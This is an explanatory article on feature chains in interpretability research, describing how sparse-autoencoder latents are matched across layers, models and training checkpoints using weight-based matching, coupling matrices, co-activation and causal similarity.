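# Chains of similar features across layers and models, and their use in tracing representations

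## What is a feature chain?

A feature chain traces something a neural network detects, such as praise in a text, through the network's layers. It links the feature that responds to praise in one layer to its closest counterpart in the next layer, and so on. For example, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) traces a feature for phrases such as "excellent performance" and "highly recommended" from layer 14 to layer 17 of the language model GPT-2 Large.

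A feature chain is a way to connect descriptions of a network's different layers. It is used in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes by looking at its internals. Researchers had fairly good tools for describing a single layer before they had any for connecting these descriptions across layers.

### The residual stream and superposition

GPT-2 Large, like most language models, is a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, a vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks read from the residual stream and add their results back into it. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev,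 Balagansky et al., 2025) describes the residual stream as the main conduit of information within the model. Because layers add to this vector instead of replacing it, information added at layer 14 can still be present at layer 17, so it makes sense to look for the same feature in neighbouring layers.

In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in several studies of chains, the residual stream has 2,304 entries per token. The model presumably represents far more than 2,304 properties of text. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by representing each feature as a direction in the 2,304-dimensional space rather than as a single entry. At most 2,304 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between them cause little interference as long as only a few features are active on any one token.

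If this is right, a single neuron takes part in many features, and someone who studies neurons one at a time will see those features mixed together. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and many concluded from them that neurons are the wrong unit to study.

That verdict is under dispute again. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in an essay that the InceptionV1 neuron detects a single feature after all, since cats' faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Some of that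 increase may come from a more generous standard. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reported. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence in favour of neurons, finding that MLP neurons are as sparse a feature basis as the learned dictionaries that most researchers had adopted instead.

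So neurons may still be usable as the units of a chain. They would still need to be matched across layers, because the numbering of neurons in one layer is unrelated to the numbering in the next. They are also inside the MLP blocks, whereas most published chains run through the residual stream.

### Sparse autoencoders

The learned dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activity of one place in a model, say the residual stream after layer 9, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden vector $x$ into a list of activations $f$:

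$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The product of each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $x$, plus a bias, gives a raw score for one dictionary entry. The function $\sigma$ then sets most scores to zero. It may zero everything below a learned threshold or keep only the $k$ largest. The vector $d_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder direction of entry $i$, and the sum adds up the directions of the active entries, each weighted by its activation. Google's published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B include dictionaries of about 16,000 entries per layer. In the one researchers commonly use for layer 20, about 71 entries are active on an average token.

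One term of the training objective penalises the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so the entries have to preserve the information in the original vector. Another term, or the fixed limit $k$, keeps the number of active entries low. Training does not specify which features the SAE should find. Researchers hope that the most efficient sparse description of the activity will use the same features as the model itself.

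A *latent* is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, consisting of a detector and a decoder direction. A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, and a latent may or may not capture exactly one. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, but many papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake a claim about a dictionary for a claim about the model.

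Latents and features do not always match one to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the training data, so a single latent may cover both. One feature can also be divided among several latents (splitting), or a specific latent can fire in place of a general one in some cases where the general one should fire (absorption). Strictly speaking, Kaneko and colleagues found latent 18,342 of one dictionary at layer 14, and the claim that it captures praise is an interpretation of the phrases on which it fires.

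### Why the dictionaries do not line up by themselves

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Training does not fix the order of an SAE's latents, so shuffling them, along with the matching rows and columns of the two weight matrices, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Latent 512 in layer 9 therefore does not correspond to latent 512 in layer 10. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) checked this on Gemma 2 in *Mechanistic Permutability*. They compared the SAE weights of neighbouring layers entry by entry in their original order and found large errors throughout.

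A good reordering solves only part of the problem, because layers don't all represent the same features. Laptev and colleagues note that latents in early layers tend to pick out low-level features, such as words that start with certain letters, and that later ones are more abstract. Some features in layer 10 may have no counterpart in layer 9, because layer 10 is the first to compute them. Building a chain therefore requires checking whether a latent has a counterpart at all, as well as finding which one it is.

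### Links, hops and chains

A *link* is a claimed correspondence between a latent in one dictionary and a latent in the next. A *chain* is a sequence of links through three or more dictionaries, and a *hop* is one step of it. Written out, a chain is a list of pairs, each with a dictionary $D_t$ and the index $i_t$ of a latent in it, together with a score $s_t$ for every hop:

$$(D_0, i_0) \xrightarrow{\;s_1\;} (D_1, i_1) \xrightarrow{\;s_2\;} \cdots \xrightarrow{\;s_n\;} (D_n, i_n), \qquad n \ge 2$$

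The praise chain in GPT-2 Large spans four dictionaries and has three hops. It starts at latent 18,342 of layer 14 and ends at latent 6,118 of layer 17. The hops have scores of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27, where each score is the share of a latent's total coupling to the next layer that goes to its strongest counterpart there.

The definition includes the scores because a rule that picks the most similar latent in the next dictionary always returns one, even when no good match exists. The indices alone do not show how close the matches are. The definition also does not compare the first latent with the last. Meaning can drift along the chain, so these two latents may differ in meaning even when every link is a good match.

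"Feature chain" is a descriptive term, since the literature has not settled on a name. Balagansky and colleagues use the term feature paths, Laptev and colleagues flow graphs, and Kaneko and colleagues feature trajectories. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, use lineages. The objects also differ slightly. Feature paths cannot fork or merge, because they come from a pairing that uses every latent exactly once. A flow graph includes the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks as well as the residual stream, so one latent can have several predecessors. A lineage ends when no candidate match reaches the required correlation of 0.5 between the two latents' activations.

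The dictionaries in a chain can follow one another in three different orders:

- **By layer.** The chain runs through successive layers of one model, as in GPT-2 Large.
- **By model.** The dictionaries come from different networks, and the question is whether those networks have learned the same features.
- **By training time.** The dictionaries come from checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different moments of its training. Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs for seven checkpoints of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

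Researchers can also avoid some of the matching by training a single dictionary for several models or layers at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes one such dictionary, the crosscoder, which learns a shared set of latents with a separate decoder for each model. The paper uses it to track features approximately from one training stage to the next.

### What it means to link two latents

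Someone who links two latents may be claiming that they point in the same direction, that they respond to the same inputs, or that one causes the other. Each claim needs different evidence.

The usual measure of how closely two directions match is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a value of 0.7 between two decoder directions is very unlikely to be an accident. The comparison takes little compute because it needs only the SAEs' weights and no text, but both vectors must be in the same space. Google's SAEs for the attention blocks of Gemma 2 2B work on vectors of 2,048 entries, taken before a further transformation, so Laptev and colleagues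 had to train their own attention SAEs before they could compare them with the residual stream.

Whether two latents respond to the same inputs is a matter of co-activation. Suvorikova and colleagues measure it with a cosine as well, this time between the two latents' records of activation over many inputs. If latent $j$ of one dictionary has activation $f_j(x)$ on input $x$, and latent $k$ of the other has $g_k(x)$, their co-activation is

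$$\frac{\sum_x f_j(x)\,g_k(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x f_j(x)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x g_k(x)^2}}$$

where the sums run over a large sample of inputs. The value is 1 when the activations are always in proportion and 0 when the two latents never fire together. To measure it one has to run text through the model, and the answer depends on which text.

Suvorikova and colleagues proved that the cosine similarity between two latents' directions and the latents' co-activation do not constrain each other, even for SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. For example, one dictionary might have a latent for praise in film reviews and another might have a latent for praise in job references. If both write in the same "praise" direction but never fire on the same token, their cosine similarity is 1 and their co-activation is 0. The reverse happens when two latents fire on exactly the same tokens but write in perpendicular directions.

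Something similar happens in trained networks. An SAE's encoder determines when a latent fires, and its decoder determines what the latent writes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how an SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a latent that almost never fires, because other latents keep becoming active in its place. Stecher and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in the Pythia models. The latents that proved most stable already had nearly their final firing patterns after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but the cosines between their decoder directions at that point and their final ones were close to those of random vectors. Linking those checkpoints by decoder direction would have missed most of the continuity.

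Neither cosine similarity nor co-activation shows whether the earlier latent causes the later one. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes this point about cosine similarity, which doesn't test whether one latent changes another. Co-activation has the same weakness, because two latents can fire together when both depend on something further upstream. Ablation tests for causation directly by removing a latent's contribution from the model's activity and measuring what changes. One can measure the effect on the next latent in the chain, as Laptev and colleagues did when they removed a predecessor and checked whether its successor stopped activating, or the effect on the model's prediction loss. This loss is the average negative log probability the model gave to the actual next token.

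"Causal" also has a second sense in this literature. Suvorikova and colleagues call two latents causally similar when removing either would change the model's output in the same way, which can be true even if neither latent influences the other. If the rest of the model acts on the latents' contributions as a fixed linear map, their causal similarity cannot exceed their co-activation, so two latents that rarely fire together cannot score high, however well their directions agree. Perpendicular latents can still have the same effect on the output, because later layers may map both directions to the same one.

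Whether a chain runs across layers, models or checkpoints limits which of these claims it can support. Within one model, layer 14 feeds into layer 15, so we can ask whether a latent in layer 14 affects a latent in layer 15. Two separate models pass no signals to each other. A checkpoint's weights are trained from earlier weights, but its activations on a given sentence are not computed from an earlier checkpoint's activations. A link between checkpoints can therefore show resemblance or shared history, but not causation in the sense that ablation tests.

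The scores in the praise chain measure more than similarity of direction, but they do not establish causation. Kaneko and colleagues calculated from the weights how strongly the next layer's detectors would respond to what each latent writes. This leaves out the biases and the competition among latents to be active, and they describe the result as potential coupling, not an exact causal contribution. Latent 18,342 writes in a direction that its successor in layer 15 can readily detect, but testing whether the successor would become inactive without it would require a separate experiment.

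## How are links found from the weights alone?

The weights of two layers' SAEs are enough to propose links between their latents without running any text through the model. Most later work of this kind builds on SAE Match (Balagansky et al., ICLR 2025), which pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one. Laptev and colleagues instead match each latent to its most similar counterpart, even if several latents then share one. Both methods compare decoders with decoders, while Kaneko and colleagues compare the decoder of one layer with the encoder of the next. These methods can give different links for the same latents because each makes a different assumption about how the two SAEs are related.

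### Matching as an assignment problem

Balagansky and colleagues started from the idea that neighbouring layers have many of the same features, listed in a different order. If so, some reordering of layer B's latents should make its decoder look like layer A's. Write $d_i^A$ for the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer A, and $\pi(i)$ for its partner at layer B. Since $\pi$ has to use every latent of layer B exactly once, it is a permutation. SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared distance:

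$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \left\| d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B \right\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives three sums:

$$\sum_i \|d_i^A\|^2 \;+\; \sum_i \|d_{\pi(i)}^B\|^2 \;-\; 2\sum_i \left\langle d_i^A,\, d_{\pi(i)}^B \right\rangle$$

The permutation $\pi$ does not affect the sum of squared lengths for layer A. It does not change the sum for layer B either, because it just reorders the terms. Only the inner products depend on $\pi$, so the permutation that minimizes the total squared distance also maximizes the total inner product.

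Matching the latents of two dictionaries one to one is a linear assignment problem, the same problem as giving each of $n$ workers one of $n$ jobs when we know how well every worker would do every job. Standard algorithms find the exact optimum in time that grows roughly with the cube of $n$. Trying every permutation would be infeasible, because two dictionaries of 16,384 latents have 16,384! possible pairings, a number with more than 60,000 digits.

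The approach comes from research on merging networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, wanted to average the weights of two separately trained networks, which only makes sense once their hidden units are in the same order. Finding that order is much harder for a deep network than for an SAE, because reordering one layer's units also rearranges the weights leading into the next layer. They proved that the general problem is NP-hard and used an approximation that improves one layer at a time. An SAE has a single hidden layer, and its inputs and outputs are in the model's own coordinates, so there is only one permutation to find, and the assignment algorithm can find the best one exactly.

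Ainsworth and colleagues matched units both by their weights and by their activations on data. The merged networks were about equally good, but matching by weights was orders of magnitude faster. This was encouraging for methods that use no data, although the study matched neurons of whole networks rather than SAE latents.

### Parameter folding

Squared distance depends on the lengths of two vectors as well as the angle between them. If both vectors have length one, however, only the angle matters:

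$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

This is the case for Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, described in *Gemma Scope*. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) reset every decoder direction to length one after each training step. Before training, they also divided the activations at each place in the model by a fixed number, because the raw sizes can differ by orders of magnitude between places. After training, they rescaled the SAEs to work on the raw vectors. Because the decoder directions have length one, a layer's scale must appear in how strongly its latents activate, and so in their thresholds.

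The thresholds belong to the activation function, JumpReLU. It keeps latent $i$'s score if the score exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$ and sets it to zero otherwise. Balagansky and colleagues observed that the average threshold in these SAEs grows through the layers of Gemma 2 along with the size of the residual stream. They therefore used the thresholds as a stand-in for scale, and moved them into the weights before matching. They call this parameter folding. For a latent with encoder row $e_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the folded values are

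$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i\, d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Folding does not change the SAE's reconstructions. It divides both the latent's score and its threshold by $\theta_i$, so the latent fires on the same inputs. It also divides the latent's activation by $\theta_i$ and multiplies its decoder direction by $\theta_i$, so the latent adds the same vector to the reconstruction as before.

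The distances between latents do change. For two folded directions that had length one, the squared distance is

$$\theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\,\theta_i\theta_j\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Suppose a latent with threshold 4 has two candidate partners. The first has cosine 0.9 with it and threshold 1, and the second has cosine 0.8 and threshold 4. Before folding, the squared distances are 0.2 and 0.4, so the first candidate is the better match because its direction is closer. Folding changes the distances to 9.8 and 6.4, and the second candidate becomes the better match because its threshold is the same as the latent's.

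By the same formula, doubling every threshold in a layer doubles every inner product with that layer and leaves the best permutation unchanged. So when matching uses decoders alone, folding can change a pairing only if thresholds differ between latents in the same layer. Growth in scale from layer to layer is not enough. Balagansky and colleagues mostly matched on encoders, decoders and biases together. In that case folding also makes the decoder count for more in the total, because it shortened the encoder rows and lengthened the decoder directions.

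The evidence for folding is mixed in quality. Folded matching gave a lower error than unfolded matching, but this was the error on folded weights, which folded matching minimises. The stronger evidence is that, with folding, matched latents were more often active together, and a language model comparing their descriptions rated the pairs as more alike.

Laptev and colleagues tested folding again on layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Folding barely changed the quality of the permutations, except when they included the encoder biases in the comparison. It did help when they used a permutation to carry activations from one dictionary to the other, because it gave the activations the right scale. We would expect both results from the algebra if thresholds vary much more between layers than within them.

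### Nearest matching

A permutation has to find a partner for every latent, and the best total may require a worse match for some of them. Laptev and colleagues use a simpler rule. They link latent $i$ of one dictionary to the latent of the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine with its own:

$$j(i) = \arg\max_k \; \cos\!\left(d_i^A,\, d_k^B\right)$$

A more general version keeps the $k$ most similar latents instead of one, so a latent can have several counterparts. Because the rule treats each latent separately, it needs only the table of cosine similarities and no assignment algorithm.

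Two source latents, $a$ and $b$, and two candidates in the next layer, $x$ and $y$, are enough to show how the results can differ. Suppose the cosines are:

| | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| $b$ | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Nearest matching links both $a$ and $b$ to $x$. One-to-one matching can link only one of them to $x$. Linking $a$ to $x$ and $b$ to $y$ gives a total of 1.20, while linking $a$ to $y$ and $b$ to $x$ gives 1.73. One-to-one matching chooses the higher total, so it links $a$ to $y$ even though $x$ is the best match for $a$, because $b$ has no good alternative to $x$.

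The cosines alone cannot determine which answer is better, because that depends on what the latents capture. If $a$ and $b$ are two halves of a feature that the next dictionary covers with the single latent $x$, nearest matching is right. If $y$ is the true successor of $a$ and $x$ just happens to be slightly closer, one-to-one matching is right, because it gives $x$ to $b$, which would lose more similarity than $a$ if matched to another latent.

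Nearest matching also depends on the starting layer. Going backwards in the same example, $x$ and $y$ are both closest to $a$ (0.90 against 0.88 for $x$, and 0.85 against 0.30 for $y$), which leaves $b$ without a successor. Only the link between $a$ and $x$ holds in both directions, but one-to-one matching breaks it. Laptev and colleagues mostly match backwards because they want to know where a feature came from, and a latent with no similar predecessor may be one that the current layer created.

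One-to-one matching pairs every latent, even one with no real counterpart in the other layer. When Balagansky and colleagues sorted the pairs between layers 19 and 20 by distance, the closest pairs had similar meanings, while the most distant were leftover latents with no real counterpart. A distance cutoff can remove these pairs, but it has to be set separately for each pair of layers because folded distances depend on the scale of the weights. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features do not fit a one-to-one scheme.

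Laptev and colleagues compared matching rules by using each to map the latents active at layer 14 to layer 15, then measuring how well the result reconstructed the residual stream there. Mapping each latent to its single nearest match by cosine similarity explained more of the variance than any permutation they tried. Keeping the two nearest latents, with folded weights, explained less than the single nearest but still more than the permutations. The comparison covers only one pair of layers, and a rule can reconstruct well on average while mislinking latents that rarely fire.

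Optimal transport is one compromise between the two rules. It treats each latent as an amount of material to be moved to the other dictionary, with a penalty that rises with distance. A latent can send 70% of its material to one counterpart and 30% to another, but no counterpart can receive more than its share, so the latents can't all be matched to the same one. Suvorikova and colleagues base the amounts on how strongly latents activate on text, so their version doesn't work from the weights alone. They also apply it to SAEs trained at the same place in a model, not to successive layers.

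### The coupling matrix

Two decoder directions can be similar without the later latent detecting anything that the earlier one writes. To check for that from the weights, one has to compare the earlier latent's decoder with the later latent's encoder. Multiplying the two matrices does this for all pairs at once:

$$M = W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\, W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}, \qquad M_{ji} = e_j^{(t+1)} \cdot d_i^{(t)}$$

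The entry $M_{ji}$ of the coupling matrix is how much latent $j$'s score at layer $t+1$ would rise if latent $i$ at layer $t$ became active with strength 1 and nothing else changed. For example, a later latent might detect praise but write a direction for "a five-star rating will follow". Its decoder may have little in common with an earlier praise latent's decoder, so comparing decoders would miss the link, but the pair's entry in the coupling matrix would be large.

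Kaneko and colleagues turn the entries into shares by dividing each one by the total for its source latent:

$$p_{ji} = \frac{|M_{ji}|}{\sum_{j'} |M_{j'i}|}$$

A source latent's top-1 mass, the score used for the praise chain, is the largest share of its coupling that goes to a single counterpart. In ordinary SAEs, the coupling is spread over many counterparts. Across eight language models, a latent's five strongest counterparts together had between 20% and 24% of the total on average. The praise latent's top-1 mass is much higher, at 31%, but Kaneko and colleagues had trained those dictionaries to align with each other.

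A large negative entry means that the earlier latent pushes the later one's score down, but it counts as much as a positive one because this formula takes absolute values. The strongest counterpart could be a latent that the source suppresses, so anyone building a chain should check the sign of $M_{ji}$ as well as the share. For ordinary SAEs, the matrix is also computed as if what a latent writes reached the next dictionary unchanged, so it leaves out whatever the attention and MLP blocks in between compute from it.

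Even a very concentrated coupling may mean little. As a control, Kaneko and colleagues trained a free linear map from the latents of one layer to those of the next. The five largest weights for each source latent made up 77% of the total weight on average, but one layer's scores predicted only 31% of the variance in the next layer's scores. A control that assumed the residual stream did not change between layers reached 32%. So part of any similarity between neighbouring layers comes from the residual stream changing slowly, and a method can produce sharp links in the weights without capturing anything beyond that.

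### Which weights to compare

Balagansky and colleagues tested which parts of the SAEs matter for one-to-one matching between layers 19 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each way of matching by how often matched latents were active together. Matching on decoders alone did about as well as matching on both encoders and decoders, while matching on encoders alone did badly.

Although the encoder determines when a latent fires, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) suggests why the decoder better describes the feature. The encoder row has to be roughly perpendicular to the typical activation to keep the latent from firing on most inputs, so it works more like a gate than a description of the feature. The decoder direction is what the latent adds to the reconstruction, which ties it more closely to the feature's meaning. An encoder row may also depend on which other latents its own latent has to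 be distinguished from, and these differ between dictionaries. In Google's SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder weights are identical at the start of training, so the differences between them come from training.

One way to check links is to match latents by encoder and decoder weights separately and keep the pairs on which the two agree, but these pairs may still be poor matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data and notes that the two assignments can agree on a large share of the pairs even when far fewer of those pairs are close in direction. A latent with no true counterpart still has a closest candidate, and both assignments may choose it.

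### Early layers and sparsity

SAE Match worked much better in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B than in the early ones. When a language model compared the descriptions of matched latents, it judged almost none of the pairs in the first layers to have the same meaning. That share began to rise only after layer 10. The rate at which matched latents were active together was also low in the early layers, but above zero.

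Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity. They had used the SAEs for which published descriptions existed, and in the first few layers these differ widely in how many latents are active on an average token:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 24 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 102 | 108 | 141 | 59 | 125 | 68 to 83 | 116 |

An SAE that uses 141 latents for a token probably describes it in smaller pieces than one that uses 59. If so, no one-to-one pairing can match all the latents correctly. Lieberum and colleagues had released several SAEs of differing sparsity for each place in the model, so Balagansky and colleagues could pick a set that used more similar numbers of latents per token. With this set, matched latents approximated the next layer's residual stream clearly better.

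Sparsity probably doesn't explain everything. The numbers are already even from layer 5 to layer 10, between 68 and 77, yet the judged similarity stayed low until after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions a poor basis for comparison. Early layers may also change their features faster, which would leave fewer true links to find.

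The overall level of sparsity also matters, even when it is the same in both SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues tried five levels on layers 20 and 21 and found that the matched latents explained the most variance in the next residual stream when about 70 latents were active. With fewer, the SAEs left out too much of the original vector. With more than 100, there were more latents to match, and more wrong matches added noise. However, the model's prediction loss kept improving as the number of active latents rose, so the best number depends on the measure. The figure of 70 also comes from only one pair of layers in one model.

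### When directions cannot be compared

Methods based on decoders can only find a feature that keeps roughly the same direction. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* gives an idea of how much they miss. In layer 8 of Pythia-160M, it looked for cases where a latent in the residual stream and a latent in the MLP's output together predicted a latent after the layer. In 38,125 of these combinations, removing the MLP latent changed the later one by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of those, neither earlier latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the later one. In a partial test on a larger model, Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 54%.

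Removing the MLP latent had a strong effect in 70% of cases where its cosine with the later latent was at least 0.7, compared with 15% of all the combinations tested. So a high cosine is decent evidence of a link, although a low one only weakly suggests that there is none.

All of these methods also need the two dictionaries to share coordinates. Within one model, the residual stream provides shared coordinates. Google's attention SAEs do not use these coordinates, because Lieberum and colleagues trained them on the outputs of the attention heads, before the model applies a final linear map and a normalisation step. Laptev and colleagues trained new SAEs, but in principle one could instead pass the existing decoder directions through the linear map and the fixed part of the normalisation.

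Separately trained models pose a more basic problem, because their weights may not be directly comparable. The residual stream has 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, so their latents' weight vectors can't be compared by cosine. Even two models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, need not use the same direction for the same feature. Two latents that both capture praise could have a cosine close to zero, and comparing their weights directly would show no link.

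## How are links found from what features respond to?

Researchers can link latents whose directions have nothing in common by checking whether they respond to the same text. A praise latent in GPT-2 Large and one in Gemma 2 2B, for example, should both fire on "highly recommended". Within one model, the same approach can link latents whose direction changes from layer to layer. Comparing responses takes far more computation than comparing weights.

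### Correlation and overlap

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, scored every pair of latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, more than 6 billion pairs in all. They also tried the cosine between decoder directions, but dropped it after unpromising early results. One of the four scores they kept is the Pearson correlation between two latents' activations $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ over many tokens $x$:

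$$r = \frac{\sum_x (f(x)-\bar f)(g(x)-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (f(x)-\bar f)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_x (g(x)-\bar g)^2}}$$

Here $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are the average activations. The other three scores ignore strength and only count firings. If $U$ is the set of tokens on which the earlier (upstream) latent fires and $D$ the set for the later (downstream) one, they are

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}$$

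Suppose an earlier latent for animals fires on 1,000 tokens, a later one for sheep fires on 200, and they fire together on 190. Their Jaccard similarity and sufficiency are both only 0.19, because the animal latent mostly fires without the sheep latent. But necessity is 0.95, because the sheep latent rarely fires unless the animal latent does. Necessity can therefore detect a general feature that becomes more specific, which Jaccard similarity would miss.

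To count firings, Balcells and colleagues treated a latent as active when it reached 20% of its own maximum activation. Maximum activations vary so much between latents that a fixed cutoff would count some latents as never active and others as almost always active.

Pearson correlation differs from co-activation only in subtracting each latent's average activation first. This makes almost no difference for latents that fire on one token in a thousand, but it can matter a lot for latents that fire often. For example, two unrelated latents that are each active at constant strength on a random half of all tokens have a correlation of 0 but a co-activation of 0.5. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs with 16 of 64 latents active on each token, and the best one-to-one matching had an average co-activation of 0.57 but an average correlation of 0.48.

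The result also depends on whether the calculation includes tokens on which only one of the two latents fires. *SharedSAE* (2026), which compares latents across language models, keeps these tokens because they show real differences between the latents. Without them, two latents that rarely fire together could look like a perfect match only because their activation strengths agree on the few tokens where both fire.

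Once every pair has a score, latents can again be matched one-to-one or each to its nearest counterpart. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) does both. For one-to-one links, it repeatedly picks the unmatched pair with the highest correlation. This is simpler than solving the assignment problem but can give a lower total correlation, because an early pick may take another latent's only good partner. For many-to-one links, it matches each latent to its most correlated counterpart. As *SharedSAE* points out, the average correlation of these nearest matches is an upper bound for any one-to-one matching, so if that average is low, every one-to-one matching will also have a low average.

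### How much text it takes

Most latents fire rarely, and two rare latents have few chances to fire together. Balcells and colleagues found that with 2 million tokens of text, at least 96% of pairs with one latent in layer 4 and one in layer 5 fired together ten times or fewer. With 10 million tokens, this share was still 86%. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated, but two very rare latents with a real link would also fire together only a few times. A high correlation based on so few joint firings may also be a coincidence.

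They chose 10 million tokens after comparing the correlations with those from a run on 100 million. The scores differed by 0.00019 on average, but many scores are close to zero anyway, so the average could be tiny even if the scores of rare latents changed a lot.

Ten million tokens and about 300,000 latents give 3 trillion activations, too many to store. Balcells and colleagues therefore processed the text in batches and kept only running totals for each pair of latents, such as counts and sums of squares. The finished scores still took up about 100 GB.

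Balcells and colleagues set the correlation at which two latents count as equivalent by showing an experimenter random pairs with their descriptions and adjusting the threshold according to the answers. They arrived at about 0.95, far stricter than the 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues required for lineages across checkpoints. In one pair with a correlation of 0.66, one latent was described as military and government names and the other as the Montreal Canadiens, a hockey team. However, the language model GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, and Balcells and colleagues warn that they are often inaccurate. Some pairs may have been judged not equivalent because of a bad description rather than a bad link.

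### Three kinds of similarity

Besides decoder cosine and co-activation, Suvorikova and colleagues use causal similarity, which compares two latents' effects on the model's output. They define all three for two SAEs trained at the same place in a model. Let $a(x)$ be the model's activity there, $h_j(x)$ the activation of latent $j$ and $d_j$ its decoder direction, with length one. If $F$ stands for the rest of the model, removing latent $j$ changes the output by

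$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - h_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$$

With $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over inputs, the three similarities between latent $j$ of one SAE and latent $k$ of the other are:

| Similarity | What it compares | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | Directions | $\langle d_j, d_k\rangle$ |
| Activation | Firing patterns | $\rho_{jk}$, the co-activation of the two latents |
| Causal | Changes in the output | $\mathbb{E}\langle e_j, e_k\rangle \,/\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}$ |

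Two small constructions prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity do not constrain each other. In one, the activity is always $a = zg$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ might be the strength of praise. One latent has activation $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and 0 otherwise. Another has activation $z$ when $z$ is above 2, and 0 otherwise. Both have decoder direction $g$, and together they reconstruct every input exactly. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire together, so their activation similarity is 0. A standard encoder could not switch the first latent off as praise gets stronger, so for a trained SAE to have these latents, the activity for weak and strong praise would also have to differ in some other direction.

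In the other construction, $a = z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Two latents both have activation $z$, and their decoder directions are $g_1$ and $g_2$. The reconstruction is again exact, but now the activation similarity is 1 and the decoder similarity is 0.

Trained SAEs show milder versions of this. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) compares image and text latents in four models that process both. Even when the activations of an image latent and a text latent correlate at 0.8 or higher, their directions usually differ. In CLIP, the cosine distance between the image and text directions was 0.42 for "baseball" and 0.50 for "policeman", where 0 would mean the same direction.

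The causal measure depends on both of the others. Suppose that the rest of the model is linear, up to a constant, so that a matrix $J$ turns any change in the activity into a change in the output. Removing latent $j$ then changes the output by $-h_j(x)\,J d_j$. The activation varies with the input but $J d_j$ does not, so the average separates into two factors:

$$\text{causal similarity} = \underbrace{\rho_{jk}}_{\text{co-activation}} \times \underbrace{\cos\big(J d_j,\, J d_k\big)}_{\text{transformed cosine}}$$

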